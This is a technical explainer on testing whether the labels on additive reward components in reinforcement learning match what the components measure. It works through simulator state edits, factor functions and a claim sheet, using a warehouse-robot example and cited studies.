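# Testing reward component labels by editing simulator states

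## Reward components, their labels and what can go wrong with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation (for a robot, say, its position, speed and load), and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward for that step. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement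 Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives formal definitions of these terms.

In many control tasks the designer wants several things at once and adds them up. The reward is then additive:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ the state after it, each rᵢ a reward component and wᵢ its weight. The components are combined linearly, but each one can itself be non-linear. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) list the components of Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. They cover landing, crashing, fuel use, tilt, speed, distance from the pad and contact of the legs with the ground. The researchers also prove that an action's value splits the same way as the reward, into a weighted sum of one value per component. An engineer can therefore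 ask how much future "crash" penalty an agent expects, as well as how much reward overall.

In a simpler, invented example, a warehouse robot's reward has three components: "progress" for moving towards the delivery point, "collision" for hitting things and "energy" for the power it draws. People read these labels as statements of what the components measure, but training doesn't use them. If someone swapped the words "collision" and "energy" in the source file, the agent would learn the same policy, but charts of those two components would mislead engineers. Because training won't correct a wrong label, someone has to check the labels. One way is to take a state from the simulator, change one thing in it, such as whether a shelf stands in the robot's path, and record how every component changes.

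### Where labels come from

Often a programmer writes the term in code and names it. The usual problem is that the code computes something close to what the name describes, or computes that plus something else. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, defines its hand-written collision term as −(α + 0.1|v|) whenever a collision occurs, where v is the car's speed and α is a number drawn between 0 and 3 during training. At a speed of 20, the speed part alone subtracts 2 points, more than the average α. A designer may well want to penalize fast crashes more, but a reader who takes the "collision" total for a count of collisions will misread it, because one fast crash can outweigh two slow ones.

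The navigation model in *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) has two reward terms under the heading of collision avoidance. One subtracts 200 when the robot hits something. The other subtracts a small amount at every step, even without contact, that depends on the distance to the centre of the nearest obstacle. Because the code measures to the centre, the penalty differs between a wide obstacle and a narrow one at the same gap from the robot's bumper.

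Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) name one reward term more carefully in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*. They compute it from normalised heating, carbon dioxide and lamp commands, call it an "actuation proxy", and warn that it does not measure physical energy. Calling it "energy" would have made the label wrong without changing the code.

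Engineers can also train a network to produce the component from measurements of the factor, the thing in the world that the label names. One possible fault is that the network learns to respond to something that only accompanies the factor in the training data. *SAFER* (2026) describes such a case in a planner for self-driving cars. The planner has a collision-risk head, a branch of the network that estimates whether a crash will have happened by a given step of an imagined future. Hard braking tends to occur in driving data when there is danger, so the head can learn to treat braking as a sign of an approaching crash. It may then rate a braking car as riskier, which is the reverse of what a planner needs. *SAFER* counters this by adding a penalty during training whenever the head rates the braked version of an imagined future as riskier. The head contributes to the planner's score, not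 to a reward, but a learned "collision" component could go wrong in the same way.

What a component measures may also differ from what its name suggests, and a perfectly trained network will then reproduce the difference. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) discusses a driving model with one head for each named part of a driving score. The model's traffic-light compliance head gives the maximum score when the scene contains no traffic light. This is a reasonable scoring convention, but a reader who sees a high "traffic-light compliance" score will tend to picture a car stopping at a red light.

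Other components are labelled after they are learned. Some methods receive only the total reward and learn to split it, and a person then looks at the parts and names them. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) points out that any reward can be split in infinitely many ways that have the correct sum. For example, each of n parts can get an equal share, R/n, or one part can get everything and the rest zero. A correct sum therefore doesn't show what any part means. The paper's own method prefers splits in which an agent that pursues one part collects little of the others. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, a good run assigned one corner to each of four parts. Two other runs, picked to show how training can go wrong, put three corners or all four into a single part. The label "top-left corner" would fit one part from the good run but no part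 from a run that put all four corners together, even though the parts have the correct sum in both.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found a mild form of this in the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. Output 0 held the reward for filling holes when they trained the outputs on the true sub-rewards, but it held the reward for hitting the gopher when the network had to find the split from the total alone. They identified the second assignment by inspecting the outputs after training.

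### What people do with labels

Wrong labels matter because explanation methods rely heavily on them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the actions' values component by component. Suppose the warehouse robot slows down at a junction, and comparing slowing with driving on gives −4 for "progress", +5 for "collision" and +1 for "energy". The total is +2, so slowing wins. A chart of many such differences is hard to take in, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, together with the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. In this example, "collision" alone (5) outweighs the lost progress (4), so "energy" is left out. The engineer reads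 that the robot slowed down to avoid a collision, despite losing some progress.

The explanation that a robot slowed down to avoid a collision may be false even if the arithmetic behind it is correct. If the "collision" component actually penalises speed, the robot slowed down because the component rewards going slowly, and it would do the same in an empty hall.

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared learned component values with exact ones in a small grid world and found that one earlier learning method produced values that did not match the agent's actual policy. This comparison tested the forecasts but not the component names, which the study took as given from the environment's code. In Lunar Lander, the study's charts showed that "velocity" and "landing-pad distance", terms that designers had added to make learning easier, governed nearly all the decisions, while the crash penalty hardly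 mattered. This finding is useful to a practitioner only if the component labeled "velocity" actually reflects the lander's velocity.

Ordinary users also rely on the labels. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports studies in which component-by-component explanations helped people identify an agent's priorities.

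Debugging raises the stakes, because engineers change the reward on the strength of what they read. MacGlashan and colleagues built SAC-D, a version of a common learning algorithm that keeps a separate value estimate for each component, and with it a measure they call influence. It captures how much the pull on the agent's action would change if one component disappeared:

Iᵢ = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ equals wᵢQᵢ, a component's influence depends on how steeply its weighted value changes with the action. A component that contributes a large value therefore has little influence if that value barely changes with the action.

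In a walking task with obstacles, the "failure" component, a penalty for falling, had most of the influence early in training, and the agent tended to stand still. When MacGlashan and colleagues cut the component's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the agent made better early progress. Their diagnosis depended on "failure" measuring falls. If the component had responded to leg movement instead, the influence chart would have looked much the same, and the engineers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that value estimates represent what the agent has learned to expect, which may be wrong; a component's label may be wrong too.

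Language models now name some reward components. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, gave a language model the reward code for a system of four connected water tanks and asked it to rewrite the code as separate components with concise names. Other language models then used the components to answer an operator's questions. The reward penalises squared errors in two water levels and the squared change in pump commands between steps. In the printed answers, the penalty on pump commands appears as "control effort". A pump running steadily at full power adds nothing to this penalty, so an operator who takes "control effort" to mean how hard the pumps are working will be mistaken. Kim and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy in matching questions to explanation tools, but no accuracy for the component names. The printed instructions for the model that checks the others' work cover generated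 policies but not the component names.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

Suppose the warehouse robot's "collision" component is the output of a network that engineers trained to give −1 when a step ends in contact and 0 otherwise. The figures here are invented. The training set has 10,000 steps. Most come from normal operation, where a limiter keeps the robot slow and contact is rare. But 200 come from trials in a crowded aisle with the limiter off. The log kept only the final step of each trial, and 190 of the trials ended in a crash. In the training set, contact and high speed therefore nearly always occur together.

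| Kind of step | Number in the training set | Output if the component reads contact | Output if it reads speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no contact | 9,790 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, contact | 190 | −1 | −1 |
| Slow, contact | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Fast, no contact | 10 | 0 | −1 |

A component that reads only speed is right on 9,980 of 10,000 steps (99.8%). Speed here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the factor in the training data and that the component uses instead of the factor. A genuine contact detector could have the same score if its training signal came from a bumper switch with an error rate of one in 500. Fresh test data from the same source would not help to tell the two apart, because it has the same mixture of steps. If the 20 steps that the speed component gets wrong were missing, the two components would agree on every example, and no measure of accuracy computed on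 the data could distinguish them, however large the data set.

Editing the simulator state distinguishes a component that responds to contact from one that responds to speed. If the original state is a slow step in a clear aisle, raising the speed from 0.5 to 2 metres per second with the aisle still clear leaves the contact component at 0 and lowers the speed component to −1. If the speed instead stays at 0.5 and a shelf is placed where the same action will run into it, the contact component drops to −1 and the speed component stays at 0. Both edits are necessary because a network might have learned to respond only when contact and high speed occur together. Such a component is right on 99.9% of the training set. It passes the speed edit because there is no contact, but fails the shelf edit because the speed is low.

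The engineers should look harder at the 20 awkward steps, but these logged steps differ from the rest in more than speed and contact. The ten slow collisions may all have happened in one narrow aisle, or with a heavy load, so a wrong output on them could come from the aisle, the load, or the combination of low speed and contact. An edit compares a state with a near-copy of itself, so a difference in the output has far fewer possible causes.

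A label is *faithful* if its component changes as it should when the factor it names changes, and stays the same when only other things change. Accuracy on the training distribution, the states and steps on which the component was learned, is only indirect evidence of whether the label is faithful. A *state edit* is a deliberate change to one part of a simulated state with the rest held fixed. Simulators suit this work because an engineer can set a speed or move a shelf directly, and can create combinations that rarely or never appear in the log.

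### How much direct evidence there is

Five targeted searches of the research literature, up to December 2026, found no published study that runs the full test, which edits one factor at a time in a control task with a labelled additive reward and records how each component responds. Such a study may exist, but without one to cite, we cannot yet say how often named components fail.

The greenhouse audit by Bie and colleagues comes closest to such a test. It follows seven named components through training, a recalibrated simulator and the records of real greenhouses, and shows that a component's meaning can change between settings. The simulator added up 96 scores a day where the real logs gave one, which produced an apparent gap of about five reward units in "temperature comfort". Once the scales matched, the gap shrank to between 0.07 and 0.10. A difference in the carbon dioxide component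 remained because the simulator checks sunlight at every time step, while the logs allow only a daily proxy. The audit does test whether a label carries over between settings, but it does not edit single factors, so it cannot show whether a component responds to its own factor or to another that varies with it.

Editing itself has better support, though the evidence comes from models with a single output. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines a network that had learned a reward by regression and closely matched the true reward in the training environment. A saliency map, which shows the pixels that affect the output most, suggested that the network was following a different rule. Tests on hand-made transitions confirmed this. The learned reward departed sharply from the true one, and in a changed environment it would have drawn the agent to an object that destroys the goal.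 This is the most relevant of the borrowed results because it concerns a learned reward for an agent that acts, and it shows high accuracy and a wrong rule in the same network. However, the network had no labelled components to compare.

Another precedent comes from reward models for language models, which score written answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) edits correct answers to make them wrong and wrong answers to make them correct, using 100 pairs in each direction for every data set. It reports the average change in score and the share of scores that move the right way. These measurements are easy to apply to reward components, but the edits are harder to transfer because changing a sentence is different from changing a physical state.

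Robotics offers evidence on a larger scale, though from recorded video. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that judge robot behaviour, using contrasts such as a movement that achieves its effect and one that does not. Scores given during a task tended to follow elapsed time in the recording more closely than the actual state of the task. A common check is whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher, but it cannot detect this problem because any score that rises with time passes. Liang and colleagues conclude that composite rewards need a direct measurement of each component, which is essentially the argument for the present test. However, their contrasts come from real executions, so the two sides may differ in more than one way.

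Metamorphic testing is a software testing method for cases where nobody knows the exact correct output. The tester specifies how two outputs should relate when their inputs relate in a known way. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this method to trained policies. For reward components, an engineer may not know what value "collision" should have in a particular state, but can still specify that it should not change when speed changes in an empty aisle. Satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but does not guarantee it.

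## Turning a label into a claim that a test can refute

Suppose the warehouse robot brushes a hanging plastic strip and its "collision" component stays at 0. One engineer says the label is wrong, and another says a brush isn't a collision. If they decide what counts as a collision after seeing the result, no result can refute the label, so they have to write down the definition before the test.

The core of the written claim is a *factor function*, a short program that computes the factor from the simulator's state. It may use the action and the states before and after the step, but it must not call the component. If the component is hand-written, engineers should not copy its code into the factor function either, because any mistake would then appear on both sides of the comparison. In the claim, engineers also give the direction and size of the response they expect when the factor changes,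 and list what the component must ignore.

Code suits this purpose better than a longer phrase. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons, the small computing units inside a language model. They found that the labels often needed further explanation. For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", which leaves unclear what the label covers. They suggest that a programming language may be a better medium.

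### What counts as a collision

A wheeled robot always touches the floor, so a factor function that used the total contact force would always report a collision. The *Contact Sensor* page in the manual for Isaac Lab, a simulation framework for training robots, has an example of a four-legged robot with its left front foot on a block and its right front foot on the ground. By default, the sensor gives the total contact force on each foot, about 110 newtons for the left and 101 for the right. When the user asks for only the force from the block, the right foot's reading is 0. The total is also a vector sum, so the forces from two shelves squeezing a robot equally from both sides could cancel out.

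Isaac Lab's filter lists the objects to count. Genesis' *Contact and force sensors* page describes the opposite filter, which lists the parts to ignore, such as the robot's own limbs. If somebody adds a forklift to the scene, Genesis' filter counts it immediately, but Isaac Lab's misses it until an engineer adds it to the list.

The claim also needs a minimum force and a decision about severity. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains two functions that could both be labeled "collision". One counts the bodies whose contact force exceeds a threshold, and the other adds up the excess force. With a threshold of 10 newtons, a touch of 15 newtons and a crash of 300 each add 1 to the count, but they add 5 and 290 to the excess. A harder hit must therefore leave the component unchanged if the label means a count, and increase the penalty if it means severity. Both functions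 use the largest force in the sensor's recent history, so a contact can still affect the component after it has ended. The claim should specify whether that is intended.

Near misses can be hard to exclude. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, describes two distances called margin and gap. The simulator records a contact when two surfaces come closer than margin plus gap, but produces a force only when they come closer than the margin. A factor function that counts recorded contacts can therefore include near misses. One that reads forces excludes those outside the margin, but if the margin is positive, it can still include some near misses because the force begins before the surfaces meet.

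Factor functions can be wrong too. The documentation for Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments, warns of reports that contact forces were always 0 when people ran older versions of its four-legged Ant task with newer versions of a simulator interface. The Ant reward has a term named "contact cost", which would then be 0 even during contact. A factor function that uses the same forces would also detect no contact, so the two would agree even though both were wrong. Engineers should first run the factor function on a few states where the answer is obvious, such as a robot pressed against a wall.

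### Which energy

Terms of this kind commonly use one of two formulas. The first is mechanical power, P = Σ|τⱼωⱼ|, where τⱼ is the torque (turning force) of motor j and ωⱼ is its speed of rotation. The second is the sum of squared torques, Στⱼ². *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses the name "Energy" for a term built from torque times joint velocity over 29 joints. Isaac Lab offers the squared-torque version under a name that refers only to torque.

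The two formulas can rank the same motions in opposite orders. Here are two invented motions of a robot with two drive wheels:

| Motion | Torque per wheel (N·m) | Speed per wheel (rad/s) | Mechanical power (W) | Squared torque (N²·m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping up a ramp with a heavy load | 12 | 0.5 | 12 | 288 |
| Driving fast on the flat, empty | 3 | 10 | 60 | 18 |

The fast drive uses five times as much mechanical power as the climb, but the climb's squared torque is sixteen times that of the fast drive.

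The battery's output differs from both columns because an electric motor also loses heat, roughly in proportion to squared torque. If the loss is 0.2 watts per unit of squared torque, the battery supplies 69.6 watts for the climb and 63.6 for the fast drive. If the loss is 0.1, it supplies 40.8 and 61.8, so the fast drive now uses more. An engineer who wants "energy" to mean battery use therefore needs data about the motors. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) acknowledges that actual consumption depends on the hardware and is not directly measurable, and estimates it from torque times velocity. Its formula keeps the sign of each product, which treats braking energy as fully reusable. If one joint delivers 20 watts while another absorbs 20 by braking, the signed sum is 0, while the sum of absolute values is 40.

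Trained robots show the same disagreement. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated humanoid with one trained by an earlier method. In a single training run, mechanical power was 43% lower and the overall size of the joint velocities was 35% lower, but the overall size of the torques was 6% higher. An "energy" chart based on power would show a large saving, but one based on squared torque would probably show slightly higher energy use. The choice of penalty also affects what a robot learns. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration produced a less energy-efficient policy than most policies trained with a power penalty.

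The claim should specify the expected size of the response as carefully as the definition. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards low power in a robot's legs and arm through terms exp(−P/μ), where μ is half the nominal peak power. Raising P from zero to half the peak lowers such a term from 1 to 0.37, but raising it by the same amount again lowers the term only to 0.14. An engineer who expected equal edits to have equal effects would wrongly fail this component. The claim should therefore give the formula or, if the formula is unknown, at least the order in which the component should rank several edited states.

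### Factors that move together

Contact and high speed are independent factors in a state edit, even if they correlate strongly in the warehouse robot's log, because an engineer can set either one without the other. Two factors are coupled if changing one changes the other, either by definition or through the physics.

Power depends on speed by definition, so even a correct energy component would violate the claim that it must not change when speed changes. A fair claim is that it must not change when speed changes but power stays the same. An engineer can test this by doubling a wheel's torque and halving its speed.

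Contact affects power through the physics, with a delay. In MuJoCo, the force of a simple motor depends on the control signal and on the position and velocity of the part it drives, but not directly on contact. If an engineer places a shelf against the robot and holds everything else fixed, the motor force at that instant stays the same. The contact force then slows the robot, and the lower speed changes the motor force on the next step.

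If a wheel motor's torque is 2 × (10 − ω) N·m, where ω is the wheel's speed and 10 rad/s is the target, then a wheel running freely at 9 rad/s has a torque of 2 N·m and a power of 18 W. When a shelf slows the wheel to 4 rad/s, the torque rises to 12 N·m and the power to 48 W. When the wheel stalls, the torque reaches 20 N·m but the power falls to 0. A crash can therefore raise or lower the mechanical power, depending on when the engineer measures it, while squared torque rises throughout.

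The engineer therefore has to state whether the claim concerns the edited instant or what follows from it. To test the edited instant, the engineer adds a shelf, computes power from the torques and speeds at the start of the step, and expects no change in "energy". This test is sharper because less has changed. To test the consequences, the engineer lets the simulator run on, recomputes power at each step, and expects "energy" to follow it. A change in "energy" after a crash is then correct if it matches the change in power. An engineer who had simply listed contact as something to ignore would wrongly fail the component. The wording "must not respond to contact except through power" covers both cases. If the component's code reads torque after the step, when the robot has already hit the shelf, even a one-step test includes some of the consequences.

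### Missing cases and extra cases

A component can fail to respond in a case that its label covers. For example, a "collision" component that learned from bumper hits may ignore a shelf scraping the robot's side. The same component can also respond in a case that its label does not cover, such as when the robot moves fast in an empty aisle. Engineers need to look for these errors separately, because tests that include only crashes cannot find the second one.

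Huang and colleagues measured both errors, but for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL rather than reward components. They drew 300 neurons from those whose labels had scored best in a labelling project by Bills and colleagues. To find missing cases, they had a language model write sentences containing words that each label covered. To find extra cases, they collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered it. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired.

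One wrong rule can produce both errors. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and failed to fire on days that didn't follow it. Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues took sentences that fitted this label and replaced one adjective with its opposite, such as "negligible" with "drastic" to describe an impact. The neuron fired about as strongly as before. This test is close to a state edit because it changes only one thing in the sentence.

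The original scores had not revealed these faults because each was based on ten text excerpts, the five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if an excerpt contains "2001", which is unlikely. The robot's training set has the same weakness because it contains only a handful of slow collisions.

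Huang and colleagues' other test was an intervention inside the network. In their example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is" while the experimenter sets a neuron to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most of the tasks they ran, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Whether the system uses a reward component is easier to establish, since the reward formula adds it in with a known weight. What the component responds to is still an open question, so the observational test, which uses sentences written for the test, is the better template for state edits.

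Later work has focused on how to score such labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score if the tester looks only at pictures that make the neuron fire. Looking only at pictures that fit the label gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. They tested 18 scoring methods by randomly deleting half of a correct label's cases, or by adding as many wrong cases as there were correct ones. Only five methods reliably gave the damaged labels a lower score in both tests.

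Plain accuracy failed both tests, mainly because inputs without the concept dominate when the concept is rare. Contact is rare in the robot's training set, so the same problem arises there. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against relying only on newly generated examples of a concept, because the labels for such examples are incomplete. A simulator largely avoids this because the factor function can label every state, including those engineers built to test something else.

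### Adding the factor and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of why a reward model for language models scored one answer higher than another. Each explanation names a feature that may have caused the difference. A language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes both tests if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

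One feature was answering directly before giving context. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

For one reward model, 65% of the explanations from the best-performing explainer passed when the feature was added, 59% passed when it was removed, and 48% passed both tests. About a quarter of the explanations that passed the first test failed the second. Some of these may be false, though a clumsy rewrite can also make a true explanation fail.

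The pass mark is lenient, because only the direction of the change counts. If scores moved up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests. In an example about whether a MacBook has legs, adding a clarification raised the score by 5.56, while removing one lowered it by only 0.33. Both changes counted as successes. A claim about a reward component should also include the expected size of the change, which is easier when the factor has physical units.

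The case for testing both directions also applies to reward components. Suppose a "collision" component drops to −1 if there is contact or if the speed is high. Adding a shelf to a slow, clear step lowers it from 0 to −1, as the label implies. But removing the shelf from a fast crash leaves it at −1, because high speed alone is enough, so the component fails that test. A component that drops only when contact and high speed occur together fails when the shelf is added to the slow step and passes when it is removed from the fast crash.

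Engineers learn something new from removing a factor only when they start from a state in which it was already present, along with whatever usually accompanies it. If they add a shelf and then remove it, they restore the original state, and a reward component without memory returns to its original value.

### The claim sheet

The sheet below fills in the claim for the warehouse robot's two components, with invented thresholds and tolerances. In it, "energy" means mechanical power at the wheels. If chart readers take the word to mean battery use, a name such as "wheel power" would mislead fewer of them, even if the component passes every test.

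| | "Collision" | "Energy" |
|---|---|---|
| Factor function | C = 1 if any single contact exceeds 5 newtons at the end of the step, otherwise 0 | P = Σ\|τⱼωⱼ\| in watts, at the start of the step |
| Included | Any part of the robot or its load against shelves, walls, people or other robots | Both drive wheels, with braking counted as positive |
| Excluded | The floor, contact between robot and load, near misses, and a bounce that is over before the step ends | Motor heat, electronics and lifting gear |
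| Severity | Makes no difference above 5 newtons | Response is proportional to P |
| Expected response | 0 when C = 0 and −1 when C = 1, within 0.1 | −0.01 per watt, within 0.05 |
| Must ignore | Speed, load, clearance, shelf colour and motor torque, as long as C stays the same | Shelves, contact, location and exchanges of torque for speed, as long as P stays the same |
| Coupled factors | A faster robot may reach a shelf within the step, so speed edits need a clear aisle | Contact changes wheel speed and torque from the next step on |
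| Moment | End of the edited step | Start of the edited step; for later steps, recompute P each time |
| Check on the factor function | Robot pressed hard against a wall gives 1; robot parked in the open gives 0 | 3 N·m at 10 rad/s on both wheels gives 60; stalled wheels give 0 |
| Factor added | Put a shelf in the path of a slow robot in a clear aisle | Raise the torque at fixed speed in a low-power step |
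| Factor removed | Take the shelf away from a fast crash | Lower the torque at fixed speed in a high-power step |
| Refuted by | A repeatable response outside the tolerance, once engineers have checked the edit and C | A repeatable response outside the tolerance, once engineers have checked the edit and P |

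## Editing a simulator state without changing more than intended

One of the edits on the claim sheet puts a shelf in the path of a slow robot. Suppose the "collision" component is a network that receives a camera image and a feature vector, which is a short list of measurements such as speed, load and distance to the nearest obstacle. An engineer could paint a shelf into the image, change the distance in the feature vector, or place a shelf in the simulator and have the simulator produce a new image and new measurements.

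A painted shelf exists only in the image. The robot drives through it, so the factor function C stays at 0, and the feature vector still shows a clear aisle. The painted shelf may also lack a shadow or stand at an odd angle, so if the component drops to −1, the engineer can't tell whether it responded to a shelf or to strange pixels.

Changing the distance from 3 metres to 0 tests only whether the network uses that number at all. The image still shows an empty aisle, which contradicts the new distance. The edit also produces no contact, so it cannot test a claim about contact.

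Adding a shelf in the simulator changes the image and the measurements together, through the same code that produced the training data, and the robot can hit the shelf. But everything that depends on the edited variable also changes, including things the engineer wanted to hold fixed.

### Classes of edit

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts edits into three classes by what changes. The paper's examples come from Atari games; the ones below apply the same classes to the warehouse.

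| Class | Image changes | Simulator state changes | A concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Add noise to the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Repaint a shelf |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes, unintentionally | Move the robot next to a shelf, which also changes its distance to the delivery point |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that alters something relevant besides its target. In a test of reward components, the relevant concepts are the factors on the claim sheet. Moving the robot does no harm if "collision" is the only component, but it spoils a comparison that also includes "progress". An edit for "collision" should change C and no other factor on the sheet.

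### Saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Many saliency maps are made by distorting an image and recording how much the network's output changes. One method blurs a small region at a time, and another covers objects with the background colour. Atrey and colleagues object that the game could never produce such images, so the network's output for them may not be meaningful.

They also surveyed how researchers use the maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, the evidence was maps from more runs of the game, and for the other two it came from altering the image. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

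Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses by editing the game state. The first was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top and clear many bricks quickly. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the bricks alone also changes the tunnel's position relative to the ball, so they moved the ball and paddle left as well, but the original pattern did not return, which showed that the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

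The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. Every edit changed the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same course as before. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The map was right to highlight the score as worth testing, but it could not show how the agent used the score.

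The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of recorded play, one enemy's brightness had a weak but statistically clear correlation of −0.28 with its distance from the player. When the researchers themselves moved that enemy nearer and farther, the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

All three studies tested policies, not reward components, so they don't measure how often reward labels fail. But an engineer can use the same method on reward components, choosing what to edit with a saliency map and then making the edit in the simulator.

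### Tools for editing games

The games in these studies ran on the Toybox software. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes this software, which contains rebuilt versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A tester can pause a game at any point, export its state, change it and resume. The software stores settings that normally stay fixed for a whole game, such as the rules for enemies, separately from values that change between frames.

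Tosch and colleagues tested tunnelling through behaviour instead of saliency. For each brick, they gave an agent a board in which only that brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have removed the blocking brick quickly wherever it was. This agent removed it very quickly in one central column and somewhat more slowly in the column to the left, but took about equally long in most other positions. It seemed to send the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like.

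They also warn that some edits don't last. In the original Amidar, the enemies appear to follow a stored list of positions. If a tester moves an enemy, it jumps to the next position on the list one frame later. To make the change last, the tester has to replace the movement rule, which Toybox allows.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) lists the objects on screen in the original Atari games, with their category, position, size and colour. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory. The researchers found out what each byte does by comparing its values with the positions of objects, and by changing bytes and watching the picture. Their software can read the objects from memory for 44 games and lets a tester overwrite the bytes. The memory and the picture do not always match. In Ms. Pac-Man the ghosts blink, so a ghost can be in memory but missing from the frame. A factor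 function that reads memory would then count an object that an image-based component cannot detect.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) offers 50 ready-made variations of 16 games, including changed colours, speeds and mazes and missing enemies. In one variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game averaged 16.0 points in that game but −12.6 in the variation, which supports earlier findings that such agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Agents trained on the variation reached 18.1 points, so it is not simply harder. These results are again evidence about policies, but the software also accepts user-written reward functions, so an engineer could add labelled components and test them.

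Pong also shows how an edit can fail without an error message. The game stores the position of the opponent's paddle in bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 21 moves the paddle, but changing byte 50 has no effect because the game ignores the new value and overwrites it at the next step. Physics simulators have many more derived values like byte 50, and most of them aren't corrected automatically.

### The procedure in a physics simulator

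The engineer runs the same recorded action twice from one saved state, once with the edit and once without. The edited run has six steps:

1. Copy the full state.
2. Change one variable, or the smallest group of variables that together describe one physical fact.
3. Recompute the quantities that the simulator derives from the state. Then apply the action, advance to the end of the step and recompute them again.
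4. Render the camera image and rebuild the feature vector with the code that produced the training inputs, including its cropping, scaling and noise settings.
5. Score every component and evaluate every factor function.
6. Restore the saved state and score the components once more. The scores should match the original ones.

In MuJoCo, the state to copy is the "integration state", which includes positions, velocities, the internal states of motors, the clock, the control signals and any applied forces. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, two simulations with the same integration state produce identical output. The reward code may also keep its own values, such as the previous distance to the delivery point, which the engineer has to copy separately.

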